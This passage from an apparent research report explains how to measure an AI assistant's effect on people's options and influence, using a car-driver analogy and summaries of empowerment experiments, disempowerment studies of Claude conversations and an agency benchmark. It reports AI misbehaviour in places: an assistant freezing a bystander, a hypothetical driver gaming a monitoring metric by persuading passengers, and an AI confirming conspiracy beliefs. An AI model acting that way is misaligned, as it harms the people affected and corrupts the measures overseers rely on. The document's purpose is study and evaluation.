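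The model of the person matters just as much. For the passenger who always accepts the suggestion of the station, an evaluator has to estimate what they would do if they wanted the clinic. Their capability for the clinic is 1 if they would ask for it and 0 if they would agree to the station out of habit. If the same is true of the shop and the park, their individual power is 2 bits in the first case and 0 in the second. Individual power can therefore detect steering that capacity misses, but only if the model predicts the habit correctly.

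Heitzig and Potham worry that "wishful thinking" could lead an AI to a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour. In the example of the unlabelled remote control, an AI that assumed the passenger knew the buttons would calculate 2 bits of power and find no need for labels. Observation can correct the model for goals that people often pursue, but a hundred recorded trips to the station provide no direct evidence of what would have happened if the passenger had wanted to go to the clinic.

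## How could an assistant's effect on options and on influence be estimated from logs?

The examples so far have assumed probabilities, such as how often the half-obedient driver goes where the passenger asks. We can estimate these from a log of interactions, but the log must cover every stage between what the person wants and what happens. The next table shows the entries for one trip.

| Entry | Example | Use |
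|---|---|---|
| Aim, stated before any advice | Clinic | Measuring success |
| Options shown | Shop, park, clinic, station | Noticing options that the assistant leaves out |
| Recommendation | Station | Measuring steering |
| Request | Clinic | Measuring the person's influence |
| Assistant's action | Sets off for the park | Separating the assistant's choices from chance |
| Outcome | Park | Measuring options and influence |
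| Aim met | No | Measuring success |

The person's aim is the hardest item to record, because people seldom state it unless someone asks. Their request is an imperfect substitute, since a passenger who gives in to a suggestion to go to the station will ask for the station even if they originally wanted to go somewhere else. The assistant's action is easier to record, but an evaluator who holds it constant leaves out the influence that the person has through the assistant.

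### Options that nobody tries

Suppose the obedient driver's passengers ask for the shop 200 times and the park 200 times. The log then contains two places and 1 bit of influence, just like a log of people walking. The driver would also have gone to the clinic, but nobody asked. Options that nobody tries do not appear in the log, so the number of places in it is only a lower bound on a person's options. Capacity calculated from the logged requests is also a lower bound, because including requests that nobody made could raise it but not lower it.

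Statistical methods can partly account for categories that haven't yet been observed. *Neural Joint Entropy Estimation* (2020) describes an entropy estimator for ecological communities with a large, unknown number of species. It relies on the Good-Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new from the share of observations that have occurred only once. If one of 400 trips went to a museum and every other destination occurred many times, the estimated chance that the next trip would go somewhere new would be 1/400, or 0.25%. This estimate applies only if passengers go on as before. To find out what the driver would do if someone asked for a place that nobody asks for, an evaluator has to make the request.

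Influence over the options that people do use is easier to estimate, because the log contains many examples of each request and what followed.

### When requests and outcomes agree without influence

Suppose 400 trips with a driver produce the following counts. Each row is a request, and each column is where the passenger ended up.

| Request | Shop | Park | Clinic | Station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
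| Shop | 63 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Park | 12 | 63 | 12 | 13 |
| Clinic | 13 | 12 | 62 | 13 |
| Station | 12 | 13 | 13 | 62 |

The car went to the requested place on 250 trips, or 62.5%, and the other 150 trips were spread as evenly as possible. The half-obedient driver would typically produce a log like this, and so would the driver who ignores requests and follows the passenger's calendar, if the calendar agreed with the request 62.5% of the time. The mutual information between request and destination is 0.45 bits in both cases, but the second driver's passenger has no influence.

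Ay (2020), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, reduces this problem to three binary variables. Z always copies Y, whatever the value of X. But if X and Y tend to agree, X still predicts Z. X and Z share 0.47 bits of information when X and Y agree 88% of the time, and 1 bit when X and Y always agree.

Ay and Polani had earlier proposed a measure called information flow that avoids the error. Janzing and colleagues give its formula, which for requests and destinations becomes

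flow = Σ p(a) p(s|do(a)) log₂ [p(s|do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(s|do(a′))]

where do(a) means that someone sets the request to a, independently of everything else. Without the "do", as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out, the formula is ordinary mutual information. For the half-obedient driver, setting the request to the clinic gives a 62.5% chance of going there, so the flow is 0.45 bits. For the driver who reads the calendar, the chance is 25% whatever the request, so the flow is 0.

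### How to tell influence from prediction

An experiment can distinguish the two drivers. On a random 40 of the 400 trips, the evaluator keeps the request from reaching the driver. The half-obedient driver then has to pick a place at random and gets it right about 10 times in 40. The driver who reads the calendar still gets it right about 25 times.

Another experiment is to withhold the assistant at random, for instance by tossing a coin before each trip to decide whether the person gets the car or walks. The coin is unrelated to what people want, so any difference between the two groups beyond chance must come from the car. This comparison measures the assistant's effect on where people end up and how often they succeed, but not whether requests affect what the driver does, since the driver who reads the calendar would get the same results as the half-obedient one. A study of both options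 and influence therefore has to randomize both whether assistance is available and which request the assistant receives.

The log should include any random choices the assistant makes. The half-obedient driver obeys on about 200 of the 400 trips and picks at random on the other 200, and about 50 of those random picks match the request by luck. Recording these choices lets an evaluator distinguish this driver from an obedient one who keeps running into closed roads, which is necessary for the division between person, assistant and chance.

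If the assistant is a computer program, an evaluator may be able to rerun it with a different request and everything else unchanged. Ay's own solution also depends on knowing the mechanism. It treats two inputs as the same if the mechanism responds to them identically, so a request that the driver never hears contributes nothing.

When none of this is possible, the remaining approach is to adjust for the prior state by comparing only trips on which the assistant had the same information. Among trips with the same calendar entry, the calendar reader's destination no longer varies with the request, so the estimated influence correctly drops to zero. But the adjustment works only if the log includes everything the assistant used, and an evaluator may not know about the calendar.

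Adjusting for the prior state can also hide real influence. Suppose the obedient driver's passenger alternates between the shop and the park. Yesterday's destination then predicts today's request perfectly, so after adjustment the request adds 0 bits of information about today's destination, even though the driver obeys every time. In one of Ay's examples, one variable completely determines the next value of another, yet the transfer entropy between them is zero because the second variable's own past contains the same information. The adjusted estimate can therefore detect influence only if requests vary when the prior state is the same.

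### Estimating what a different assistant would have done

Off-policy evaluation uses one assistant's log to estimate how a different assistant would have performed. Businesses use it to compare recommendation systems before trying them on customers. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study its standard formula:

estimated value = (1/N) Σ [π_new(a|x) / π_log(a|x)] × R

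Here N is the number of recorded interactions, a is the assistant's action, x is the situation, including any request, and R is the result, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The fraction is the new assistant's probability of taking that action divided by the recorded assistant's, so actions that the new assistant would take more often get more weight.

The half-obedient driver made all 400 trips in the log and went to the requested place with probability 0.625. The obedient driver would go there with probability 1, so each of the 250 successes gets a weight of 1/0.625 = 1.6, and the estimated success rate is 250 × 1.6/400 = 100%. The carrier would go there with probability 0.25, so the weight is 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, and the estimate is 250 × 0.4/400 = 25%. Both estimates match the drivers' true success rates.

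The method requires overlap, meaning that the recorded assistant must sometimes take every action the new one might take. The driver who always goes to the station does not meet this requirement. Of 400 evenly spread requests in that driver's log, only the 100 for the station include the action an obedient driver would take, so the formula would estimate the obedient driver's success rate at 25% instead of 100%. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing methods for ranked recommendations fail drastically when the recorded system always does the same thing in the same situation, and proposes using the natural randomness in people's clicks instead.

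Douglas and colleagues examine how the assistant being logged should randomise its actions. If the evaluator knows nothing about the new assistant or the likely results, choosing uniformly among all actions minimises the worst-case error. With some knowledge, other designs can need far fewer observations. In one simulation, the system could recommend any of 10,000 items, and the new policy chose among the 10 best. A thousand observations from a logging policy that concentrated on the 10 most promising items gave about the same accuracy as 100,000 from uniform choice.

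That efficiency makes options harder to measure, because a log that concentrates on likely actions contains little about the unlikely ones. Uniform choice, however, sends some people who want the clinic to the park. An evaluator could limit the random variation to requests where a mistake does little harm, but would then learn less about the requests that matter most.

The formula also assumes that people would make the same requests to the new assistant. If the driver has often taken a passenger to the wrong place, the passenger may stop asking for the clinic, but might start again with an obedient driver. Reweighting the old trips can't reproduce that change. It also doesn't remove the error that small samples cause in estimates of mutual information.

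### Choosing the reference policy

For the half-obedient driver, the choice of reference policy can reverse the sign of the effect.

| Compared with | Change in options | Change in influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A person who never had the car and walks | +2 | −0.55 |
| A person who can no longer walk and is without the car today | +3 | +0.45 |
| The carrier | 0 | +0.45 |
| The obedient driver | 0 | −1.55 |

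The first two rows differ only in what the person can do without the car. In the second row, the person can no longer walk and stays at home when the car doesn't come, which leaves one possible outcome and no influence. An experiment that randomly withholds the car after people have come to depend on it measures this second row, and the car looks better in it the more it has replaced walking. To measure the first row, the evaluator has to randomise before people begin to use the car, or find comparable people who never did.

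Both rows are useful, the first for judging whether introducing the assistant was a good idea and the second for deciding whether to remove it tomorrow.

In their experiments, Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's loss of effective empowerment relative to an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner. The trained assistant leaves the box there because the user never needs that corner, whereas a random assistant would sometimes move it and free the bystander. By this comparison, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander, which Yang and colleagues call disempowerment by omission. Compared with no assistant, it has not disempowered the bystander, because the box would have stayed where it was.

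A random assistant is a convenient baseline because it has the same abilities as the trained one but no purpose. But nobody would otherwise have had a random assistant, so this comparison doesn't measure what the bystander lost when the trained assistant arrived. A report could compare the trained assistant with both a random assistant and no assistant, if it labels each comparison clearly.

The measure can also depend on the assumed behaviour. Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment by simulating runs of three steps. In the first step, the person takes a chosen action while the others act at random. Everyone then acts at random for the remaining two steps. The estimate captures whether the trained assistant has brought the person into a situation where their actions matter, but not whether it would respond to what the person does there. In the car example, every driver would behave like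 the carrier during the simulated runs, so all would score zero.

### From counts to bits

The simplest estimator of mutual information, the plug-in estimator, uses the observed frequencies in the formula as if they were the true probabilities. For the log of 400 trips, it gives the 0.45 bits found above.

Plug-in estimates of mutual information tend to be too high. Even if requests have no effect, some will happen to go with certain destinations a little more often than others, and the formula counts this accidental pattern as information. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the approximate errors for r kinds of request, s outcomes and n trips:

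- mutual information is too high by (r − 1)(s − 1)/2n
- the unsettled part, H(S|A), is too low by r(s − 1)/2n
- the variety, H(S), is too low by (s − 1)/2n

These figures are in natural units, so dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits. With four requests, four places and 400 trips, the first error is 9/800 = 0.011, or 0.016 bits, and the corrected influence is 0.44 bits. With only 40 trips, the first error is 0.16 bits, so the carrier's passengers would appear to have that much influence on average. An evaluator who compared 40 trips with a new assistant to 400 with an old one could mistake the larger error for an improvement.

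The correction doesn't narrow the margin of error. For the log of 400 trips, the 95% margin is about plus or minus 0.11 bits, so the influence lies roughly between 0.33 and 0.55 bits. Testing for zero influence requires a different calculation. If the true influence were zero, only 5% of samples of this size would give more than 0.03 bits, so chance is unlikely to explain the carrier's 0.45.

Corrections of this kind need several observations for each combination of request and outcome. If the carrier served 20 places, there would be 400 combinations, with an average of one trip for each. The plug-in estimate would then be about 0.76 bits, and the correction would remove only 0.65 bits. The correction can also remove too much. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied several corrections to measurements of information in neural networks. Where data were plentiful,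 the same type of correction removed 0.11 bits on average. Where data were sparse, it removed 3.7 bits or more on average and produced values as low as −3.17 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. Other corrections failed what the paper calls "silently", giving plausible numbers that were just as uninformative because they stayed close to the highest possible value whatever the data.

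Written requests make the problem worse. If every passenger phrases their request differently, each request appears in the log once, with one destination. The request then fully determines the recorded destination, so the plug-in estimate is the full 2 bits, even for the carrier. An evaluator has to group requests by meaning before counting them, or use a method that learns which ones are similar.

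### Estimating influence from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, presents such a method, called EELMA. It turns texts into lists of numbers, then trains neural networks to tell real futures from others, much as Myers and colleagues did for their assistant. This kind of training is called contrastive, and it gives a lower bound on the information that the networks' inputs contain about the future. EELMA takes the average difference between two scores:

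estimate = average of [score(situation and action, future) − score(situation, future)]

The difference between the two scores approximates how much knowing the action improves the prediction of the future, as in Myers and colleagues' method. Neither score is exact and their errors need not cancel, so a small residual may remain. The difference can be too high or too low, even though each training objective is a lower bound.

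Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. In both games, they could also calculate effective empowerment directly by counting states. With 800 recorded games, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. When a language model rephrased the state descriptions, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the grid puzzle and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA.

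A high rank correlation means that the method usually puts situations in the right order. But an assistant's effect is a difference in bits, and an error of 0.13 bits could hide a small effect. EELMA can also produce negative estimates. In a test where an agent had to log in to a website, the estimates for invalid attempts averaged −0.094 bits. Song and colleagues attribute such values to limited data and approximation.

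The method can also give high scores to influence that isn't useful. In a simulated retail help desk, smaller models invented invalid tool commands and got back a variety of error messages. They scored higher than the larger models because their actions affected what happened next, even though those effects didn't help the customer.

EELMA measures the influence of a language-model agent. To measure a user's influence instead, an evaluator would replace the agent's action with the user's message, and the agent's future with something the user cares about, such as the finished document or the purchase, excluding the user's own words. This extension still needs testing, which could start with simulated users and an assistant that ignores half of their requests, as in the car example, where the correct answer is 0.45 bits. Even an accurate estimate would measure only association, so the evaluator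 would also need one of the remedies for assistants that predict requests.

When the assistant is itself a language model, the probabilities may be available directly. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, define the human's share of a text as

share = [log p(text | human input) − log p(text)] / [−log p(text)]

The model computes both probabilities word by word. If a text has a probability of 1 in 1,024 without the human's input and 1 in 32 with it, the input accounts for 5 of the text's 10 bits of information, or 50%. The human share was usually highest when people supplied a full draft for polishing, lower when they supplied only a summary, and lowest when they supplied a title. The measure's ranking agreed with human judgements for 96% of 1,500 pairs of texts whose shares differed by more than 0.1.

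This method doesn't need thousands of similar conversations, and because the probabilities come from the model, an evaluator can change the input and see how they change. But it covers only the text, so it can miss cases where a user wrote most of an email but had no say in whether the assistant sent it. It also estimates a share of influence rather than an absolute amount.

### A floor from two averages

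Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a simpler calculation for logs that include people's aims. It uses the success rate P and the average number K of listed goals that each interaction satisfies, whether or not the person was pursuing them. If there are N equally likely goals, K/N is how often a goal would come about by chance. Goal revelation, the information that the course of events contains about the person's goal, is then at least

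d(P‖K/N) = P log₂ [P/(K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(1 − K/N)]

If passengers in the log of 400 trips asked for what they wanted, P is 250/400 = 0.625. Each trip ends at exactly one of the four places, so K is 1 and K/N is 0.25. The floor is therefore

0.625 × log₂(0.625/0.25) + 0.375 × log₂(0.375/0.75) = 0.826 − 0.375 = 0.45 bits.

The floor of 0.45 bits equals the plug-in estimate because the failures are spread evenly, so a failed trip shows only which place the passenger did not want. If the driver had instead gone exactly one stop too far on all 150 failed trips, the plug-in estimate would be 1.05 bits, but the floor would still be 0.45 because it ignores any pattern in the failures. For the same reason, the floor doesn't need a large table of counts. Both P and K are simple averages, and the 95% interval for the floor is 0.35 to 0.57 bits.

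Unlike the floor based on individual power, this floor allows goals to overlap. It is 0 for the assistant that runs all four errands every day, because P and K/N are both 1. An evaluator should also check whether P is above or below chance. A driver who goes anywhere except the requested place has a P of 0 but still gets a floor of log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits, because the destination rules out one goal.

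The floor is a lower bound on influence only if the person's goal affects events solely through the person's actions. This condition fails if a driver reads the passenger's goal from a calendar. The floor is still 0.45 bits in that case, but the passenger's influence is zero.

### Reporting two effects

To estimate the driver's effect, we need to compare the 400 trips with similar trips made without the car. Suppose a coin toss assigned another 400 trips to walking before anyone depended on the car. People wanted to go to each of the four places 100 times. When they wanted the clinic or the station, they walked to the nearby shop or park instead, so 200 walks ended at the shop and 200 at the park. Every walk ended where the walker had set out to go.

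| Measure | On foot | With the driver | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places observed | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Variety (bits) | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 (within 0.02) |
| Influence, corrected (bits) | 1.00 | 0.44 | −0.56 (−0.67 to −0.45) |
| Success | 50% | 62.5% | +12.5 points (5.7 to 19.3) |
| Floor (bits) | 0.21 | 0.45 | +0.24 (0.11 to 0.38) |

The evaluator can report that the driver added at least two places to the ones people already used and reduced their influence by about 0.56 bits. The number of places has no ordinary margin of error, because the uncertainty is about places nobody tried. The interval for influence treats the walkers' figure as exact. None of the 400 walks went wrong, but a failure rate as high as 0.75% would be compatible with that record, and at that rate influence on foot would be about 0.94 bits.

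All these intervals assume that the trips are independent. If 20 people made 20 trips each, one person's trips might be similar. In the extreme case where all of a person's trips are alike, the log contains only 20 independent observations, and the margin of error for the driver's influence grows from 0.11 to about 0.49 bits. Resampling by person instead of by trip gives an interval that accounts for this similarity.

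In the last row, the floor rises even though influence falls, because half the walkers wanted a place they couldn't reach. A company that tracked only the floor would report that the driver had more than doubled it, so an evaluator should report the floor and the influence estimate together.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the floor for monitoring but not for training, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. In the car example, a driver trained to raise the floor could persuade every passenger to say they want the station and then drive them there. P would be 1 and K still 1, so the formula would give the maximum of 2 bits. But the formula assumes all four goals are equally likely, and if everyone has the same goal, the destination gives no information about it. An evaluator can catch this by checking how varied the stated goals are and whether people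 stated them before the driver spoke.

A company can cause the same problem without training on the measure. If it tries many versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest floor, it selects for persuasive drivers just as effectively.

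## What have experiments and studies of real conversations measured?

Yang and colleagues compared trained assistants with a reference policy in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes, but they measured the effect on a bystander instead of the user. The simulated user and bystander each walk towards a goal, score a point for reaching it and then get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant helps the user, mainly by moving boxes.

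Yang and colleagues trained assistants with two kinds of reward. One was the user's effective empowerment, and the other rewarded the assistant for inferring the user's goal and helping the user reach it. Neither reward took the bystander into account. They then generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and recorded how often the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

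| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of reward made a large difference in the bottom two rows but no significant difference in the top two. Freezing stops the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that gets in the user's way and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment by simulating a bystander who moves at random, so it already allows for those movements and gains less by stopping them.

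With the empowerment reward, the rate of harm to the bystander fell from 56% to 31% once the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone. The further drop to 27% is within sampling error. The assistant's limited abilities caused some of the harm. In one layout where it could only push boxes, it pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run.

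The percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence, but not how much, because any reduction counts as a loss. They also depend on how the layouts were made. The generator puts some boxes around the user and keeps the rest off the bystander's path, so the user usually needs help and the bystander has influence to lose.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose overall. They call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's. The bystander loses if

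η × δ > ε

Here η is how many more trade-off actions the trained assistant takes than the reference assistant, with later actions counting for less. The bystander loses at least δ from each of these actions and gains at most ε from everything else the assistant does. For example, if the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each of five extra trade-offs, the total loss outweighs any other gains below 1 bit. This is little more than arithmetic, since it leaves open how often a trained assistant will choose such actions, which the experiments tested.

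Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the bystander's loss of influence by rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 other layouts, in which people also had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's influence in 106 of them. With the joint reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

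The equal weights are a choice about whose influence matters. Suppose the passenger's neighbour also walks to the shop or the park, and the only place to keep the car blocks the neighbour's gate. With the obedient driver, the passenger's influence rises from 1 bit to 2, while the neighbour's falls from 1 bit to 0. The sum is 2 bits with or without the car, so the joint reward is the same, although the neighbour would surely prefer that there were no car.

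### Could the same experiment measure the user's own loss?

The estimation method already produces most of the data needed for such an experiment. For each possible first action, it counts how often a person ends up in each cell after three steps. These counts are enough to calculate both the variety of end cells and the part of that variety that the person's action does not determine, but Yang and colleagues report only the difference between the two. The counts cover only the person's position, so the ability to move a box affects them only if it changes where the person can go.

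But the user has little personal influence to lose in this set-up, because the assistant can clear or block the user's path but can't move the user. The assistant is also trained with the user's estimated empowerment as its reward, so an increase in that estimate mainly shows that the training worked.

A better test would let the assistant carry the user and reward it for reaching the inferred goal. The user might then reach more goals while their own steps mattered less. Measuring this would require simulating runs in which the assistant follows its trained policy instead of acting at random, and comparing them with runs that have a random assistant and runs that have none.

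### An assistant that finishes predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes tests of the programming assistant that completes predictable text and leaves design decisions to the programmer. In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained to stop where the next text became hard to predict. The other was the same language model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion.

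| Measure | Trained to stop at decisions | Limited to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The trained assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. The 78% is only 14 of 18 participants, and its 95% interval runs from about 52% to 94%. Eleven of the 18 found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

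Participants preferred the trained assistant, even though it appears to have contributed less code to their programs. They accepted about 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the other assistant. If accepted suggestions were as long as the rest, multiplying the averages gives roughly 570 characters kept from the trained assistant and 1,430 from the other.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which a language model played the programmer on 554 programming problems. Compared with assistants trained on the same programs without the rule about predictability, the new method raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192%, nearly tripling it. One weakness is that the assistant had learned from programs written by the same model that later played the programmer, but the method also beat the alternatives when a different model played the programmer.

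Success in this simulation means passing a fixed set of tests, so it leaves out both the range of programs someone could write and their influence over which one they end up with. A second score takes effort into account by multiplying each success by

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

By this formula, a person who writes a correct 400-token program alone scores 0.82. If the assistant writes the whole program and the person only reads it, the score is 0.96. The score therefore rises as the person does less, which makes sense for a measure of saved effort but would be backwards for a measure of influence.

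### Does handing over the predictable steps cost influence?

Predictable text carries little influence, but so does some text that is hard to predict. An arbitrary variable name, for example, is hard to predict but doesn't change what the program does. An assistant that stops whenever text is hard to predict will therefore stop for trivial choices as well as important ones.

Small losses of influence can also add up. Suppose a program has 90 routine steps worth 0.1 bits each and 10 design decisions worth 3 bits each, for a total of 9 + 30 = 39 bits. If the assistant writes the routine steps and the programmer accepts them unread, the programmer keeps 30 bits, or 77%, while making a tenth of the choices. The programmer's average influence per choice rises from 0.39 bits to 3, but the total falls by 9 bits. If each routine step is a choice between two alternatives, 0.1 bits means the more likely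 one is right 98.7% of the time, so about one of the 90 steps would differ from what the programmer wanted.

A programmer who checks every suggestion and rejects the wrong ones loses none of this influence. Participants accepted fewer than one suggestion in ten and deleted some of those. But *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that keeping the final choice over an AI's output doesn't by itself establish control over the action it carries out. For example, someone can approve a block of code without knowing what it will do.

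The predictability threshold for the assistant to take over a step also matters, and it differed greatly between the two tests. In the simulation, the assistant learned to complete text with an overall probability above about 80%, or at most 0.32 bits of information. The human study used a limit of 4 bits, chosen after a pilot, which allows completions with a probability as low as 1 in 16. The probabilities came from a model that was not given the programming problem, so the text was probably more predictable to the programmer than to the model.

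In the car example, a driver with the 0.32-bit limit would set off without asking only if the passenger nearly always went to the same place. A driver with the 4-bit limit would set off without asking even if the passenger was equally likely to want any of the four destinations, because each would then carry only 2 bits.

### Signs of lost influence in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in a sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

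Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written.

| Category | Example of severe potential | Moderate or severe cases examined | Signs that it happened |
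|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted belief | The AI confirms that a user is the target of a conspiracy | 7,200 | 0.048% of all conversations |
| Distorted value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 7,883 | None found |
| Distorted action | The user hands over many personal decisions | 13,172 | 0.018% of all conversations |

The severe level occurred in 0.076% of conversations for beliefs, or about one in 1,300, and less often for the other two categories. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use.

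One Claude model screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a more capable one rated the remaining 110,233. To validate the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The rating model matched 74% of these 350 labels exactly and came within one level on 96%. The within-one-level measure is lenient, because a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every label except "severe". In a separate check, the screening step removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential or related risk factors.

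These checks are too small to establish the rarest rates. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screening. If the model wrongly rated 1% of those conversations as severe, the errors could account for the whole figure, and 50 labelled conversations can't rule that out. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. Errors can also make the rates too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to mention it. The difference between domains is more reliable, because errors would have to be far more common in conversations about relationships than in those about software to produce it.

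Among more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average in all three categories. Approval was still above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs of a distorted action, presumably because those signs often included regret. Users who still held a false belief would not know to object to it. Training an assistant on these ratings alone could therefore encourage the behaviour that Sharma and colleagues looked for.

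### Influence without options

The three categories correspond to different losses. Suppose an obedient driver tells the passenger that the station is the clinic. The passenger's requests still determine where the car goes, so influence over the destination remains 2 bits, but this distorted belief will keep the passenger from reaching a doctor. If the passenger lets the driver judge which trips are worthwhile, or asks where to go every morning and always agrees, the loss is closer to steering. Capacity does not detect any of these three losses, so the transcripts provide evidence missing from the formal measure.

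Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself or count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered under their definition. They coded reliance on the AI separately, with "cannot function without AI" as the severe level. This is the study's closest measure of whether people could manage if the assistant were withdrawn.

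The study doesn't measure people's options. It defines empowerment within a given situation, so a prisoner and a millionaire could be equally empowered if both saw their circumstances accurately and acted on their own values. Sharma and colleagues leave the question of how AI narrows people's available actions to future work. The scale also has no level for improvement, so a conversation that changed nothing would get the same rating as one that opened up a new career. A low rate of disempowerment therefore doesn't establish Anthropic's claim that the AI's influence in personal matters is helpful and "often empowering" in the vast majority of cases, though the claim may well be true.

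### What adoption figures leave out

Companies and governments often track how many people use AI or how much work it does. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that such figures don't distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. If AI wrote everyone's code, people might have lost control of their software, or they might be building things they couldn't have built before.

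Once driving has replaced walking in the car example, the passenger's influence is 2 bits with the obedient driver, 0.45 bits with the half-obedient one and 0 bits with the carrier, yet adoption is 100% in all three cases. Adoption also doesn't show whether options have increased, since the driver who always goes to the station could have just as many passengers.

The post suggests adding interviews and tests of whether people notice AI decisions they ought to reject. A commenter objects that the mistakes planted in such tests tend to be the kind testers expect, and that an organisation may fail to act even when its staff spot a problem. For example, someone worried about liability might notice an error and keep quiet.

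Classifying who leads a conversation gives more information than counting users. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. They classified 72% as led by the human with help from the AI, and 18.2% as done by the AI alone or with minimal human input. For making presentations, the AI did the work alone or with minimal human input in 58.7% of conversations. People reworked the AI's output more often than they used it unchanged, and the share who left it unchanged fell from 21% for trivial tasks to 13% for those with the highest stakes.

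These results are evidence against the idea that most users passively accept what they get, but the classifications are hard to verify. For each feature, Shao and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations from another data set. Agreement started at 56%, and they revised the model's instructions until it reached 100% on the same sample. Because they tested the revised instructions on the conversations they had used to revise them, the 100% agreement is weak evidence that the model labeled the other quarter of a million conversations correctly.

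The scale also measures involvement, which is not quite the same as influence. A passenger who names a destination and then falls asleep provides minimal input, but still determines where an obedient driver goes. A passenger who argues with the driver for the whole trip without changing anything is highly involved but has no influence.

### Benchmarks of support for agency

Researchers have also built benchmarks, standard sets of tests for comparing AI models. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately through action. The researchers chose six behaviours that should support agency and wrote 500 tests for each with the help of a language model. Another model judged the responses of 25 assistants, starting each response at ten points and deducting points for each fault. The table gives the average scores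 as percentages of the maximum.

| Behaviour | What the user's message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | A request without some crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | A decision that sets an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, against money or a similar benefit | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | A paragraph with one false statement | 39.6% |
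| Deferring important decisions | A plea to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | An invitation to become a partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |

The developers' rankings differed by behaviour. Anthropic's models scored 59.5% for deferring important decisions and xAI's 17.8%, but for avoiding value manipulation Anthropic's scored 25.1% and xAI's 52.0%. A single score for agency would hide this reversal. The results describe models available in 2025, and scores can change quickly between versions. Some Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored 12 to 24%.

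People also disagreed about what supports agency. In a check with 468 human raters, agreement between each rater and the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judging model's agreement with the average human score was higher, at 0.58. The model may be a fair stand-in for average opinion, but average opinion is an unreliable standard when individuals differ this much.

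Deferring decisions is the most contentious of the six. Suppose a passenger tells the obedient driver, "You pick." If the driver picks, it does what the passenger asked but also makes the decision, while refusing leaves the passenger with a decision they didn't want. The benchmark favours refusal when the decision is important. Capacity is 2 bits either way, because the four ordinary requests still lead to four places and "you pick" adds no new place.

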